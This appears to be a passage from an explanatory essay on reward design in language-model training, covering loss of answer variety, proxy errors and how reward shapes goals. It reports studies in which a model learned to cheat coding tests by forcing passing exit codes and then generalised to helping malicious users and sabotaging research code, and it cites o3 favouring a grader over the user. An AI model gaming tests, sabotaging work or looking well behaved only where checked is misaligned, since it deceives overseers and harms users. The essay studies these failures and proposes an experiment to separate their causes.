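| The KL penalty has the wrong form or scope | Match a group target, or penalise changes only among correct answers | The objective |
| Annotators prefer typical text | Ask for several answers at once | Only the prompt |

Fixing a loss of variety doesn't prove what caused it. For example, a bonus for rare answers could restore variety even if the update rule had caused the loss. The strongest evidence for an expressivity gap would be that better optimisation with a fixed score failed to produce the wanted mixture, while changing the objective succeeded. The results so far support a weaker conclusion, that fixed scores don't protect variety and several features of ordinary training reduce it.

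Developers can sometimes avoid the gap by asking for variety within one response, as with the list of ten books. *Escaping the Mode* describes a reward for a whole set of answers, and reports more varied answers in question answering and medical diagnosis. A doctor who wants a list of possible diagnoses can get it in one response, so the model doesn't need to give a different diagnosis each time.

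### When a narrow habit spreads

Some failures come from how a model generalises rather than from which answers the objective favours. Researchers at Anthropic studied one such failure in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They used extra training documents or prompts to tell a model how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in real coding environments where those cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit with a code that counted as passing the tests.

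The model learned to cheat on tests, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to such cheating. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and in one evaluation tried to sabotage research code in 12% of runs. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it look well behaved in similar chats, but the problems persisted in agent tasks.

The original fault was a proxy error, because the coding tests rewarded cheating that the designers did not want. The tests did not reward helping malicious users, but the model generalised from cheating to other kinds of misconduct. Someone reviewing only the training scores would not have predicted how far this would go.

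Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and changing the prompt reduced it by 75–90%. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, and it still cheated in more than 99% of cases. The reward function and the rewarded behaviour were nearly the same with and without this change, so neither can account for the difference. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to follow permission to exploit a test instead of learning to disregard what people wanted.

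This is strong evidence that generalisation can matter independently of the reward. A less striking reading is that permitting cheating in the prompt removed the conflict between the instructions and a score that rewards cheating, without changing the scorer. The researchers also deliberately taught the model about the cheats, so the experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, not how often models learn to cheat unaided.

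### Reward shapes a model without being its goal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people should not assume a trained model wants reward. In the methods he discusses, reward determines how an algorithm changes the network. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The resulting updates strengthen whatever internal processes led the robot to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training, but it won't necessarily want to press the button. If it never pressed the button during training, no reward reinforced doing so.

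Turner's argument weakens the inference from theorems about rewards to claims about trained models' goals. The theorems compare policies by their expected reward, but they do not determine what a network with a high expected reward will try to do in a new situation. A model that tries to satisfy the user and one that tries to satisfy an accurate grader earn the same reward, and a more expressive objective would not distinguish them if it also scored them equally.

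A model can also acquire a goal that its reward cannot express. When each conversation is scored separately, no scoring rule can require that John and Amanda receive the same salary advice while leaving open what that advice is. A model trained on such scores might still learn a single rule for salary advice that ignores names, because that rule is easier to learn. The impossibility result therefore shows only that the scores cannot guarantee equal treatment.

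Recent models do seem to pay attention to reward, as o3 did when it favoured the grader over the user, and as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. This does not contradict Turner's argument, because training can reinforce attention to a scorer like any other useful habit. Developers should therefore test for reward-seeking, since they cannot rule it out from how the algorithm works.

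The more important reply is that the objective determines which behaviours training reinforces, whatever goal the model has. If biographies of men score half a point lower, training makes the model write fewer of them, whether or not it represents the score. The expressivity results therefore describe the pressures on a policy, and these predict behaviour better the longer training runs and the more closely its situations match those where people use the model.

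### An experiment that varies both causes

None of these studies varies the accuracy of the scorer and the form of the objective independently on the same agent task. Damani and colleagues' work on calibration changed the score but kept the type of objective, while Orney and colleagues changed the objective but kept the verifier. To compare the two causes, researchers would need to test all four combinations of scorer and objective.

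Finding software bugs would be a suitable task. Researchers could plant ten bugs in each of many programs and have an agent submit one bug report per run. An accurate scorer would check each report against the planted bugs, while an inaccurate one would accept any convincing report, including some that describe invented bugs. One objective would average the scores of single runs, and the other would count the different bugs the scorer accepted in each set of eight runs.

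If both causes matter, the results should look roughly like this:

| | Average score of single runs | Number of different bugs in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate scorer | Real bugs, but often the same one | Many different real bugs |
| Scorer that accepts convincing inventions | Invented bugs, often the same one | Many different invented bugs |

The researchers would measure invented reports and repeated reports separately, using the accurate scorer in all four cases. If correcting the scorer removed most invented reports under both objectives, proxy errors would be their main cause. If changing the objective removed most repeated reports with both scorers, the expressivity gap would be their main cause. The bottom-right case matters because the two causes might make each other worse. Each program has only ten real bugs, but an agent can invent any number, so an objective that rewards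 variety could encourage more invented reports than the simple average does.

A fair comparison would start all four cases from the same model and use the same number of runs and several random seeds. It would also measure results at matching distances from the original model, since one objective might otherwise seem better only because it changed the model less. Training the single-run version for longer and with different update rules would show whether repetition came from poor optimisation.

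The researchers could then test the agents on unfamiliar programs and on tasks with no scorer. They could also repeat the training with prompts that permit invented reports, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did with cheating. If permission reduced dishonesty on other tasks while the agents kept inventing bugs in training, that difference would come from generalisation. The planted bugs would make the task artificial, but researchers would know the right score for every report.
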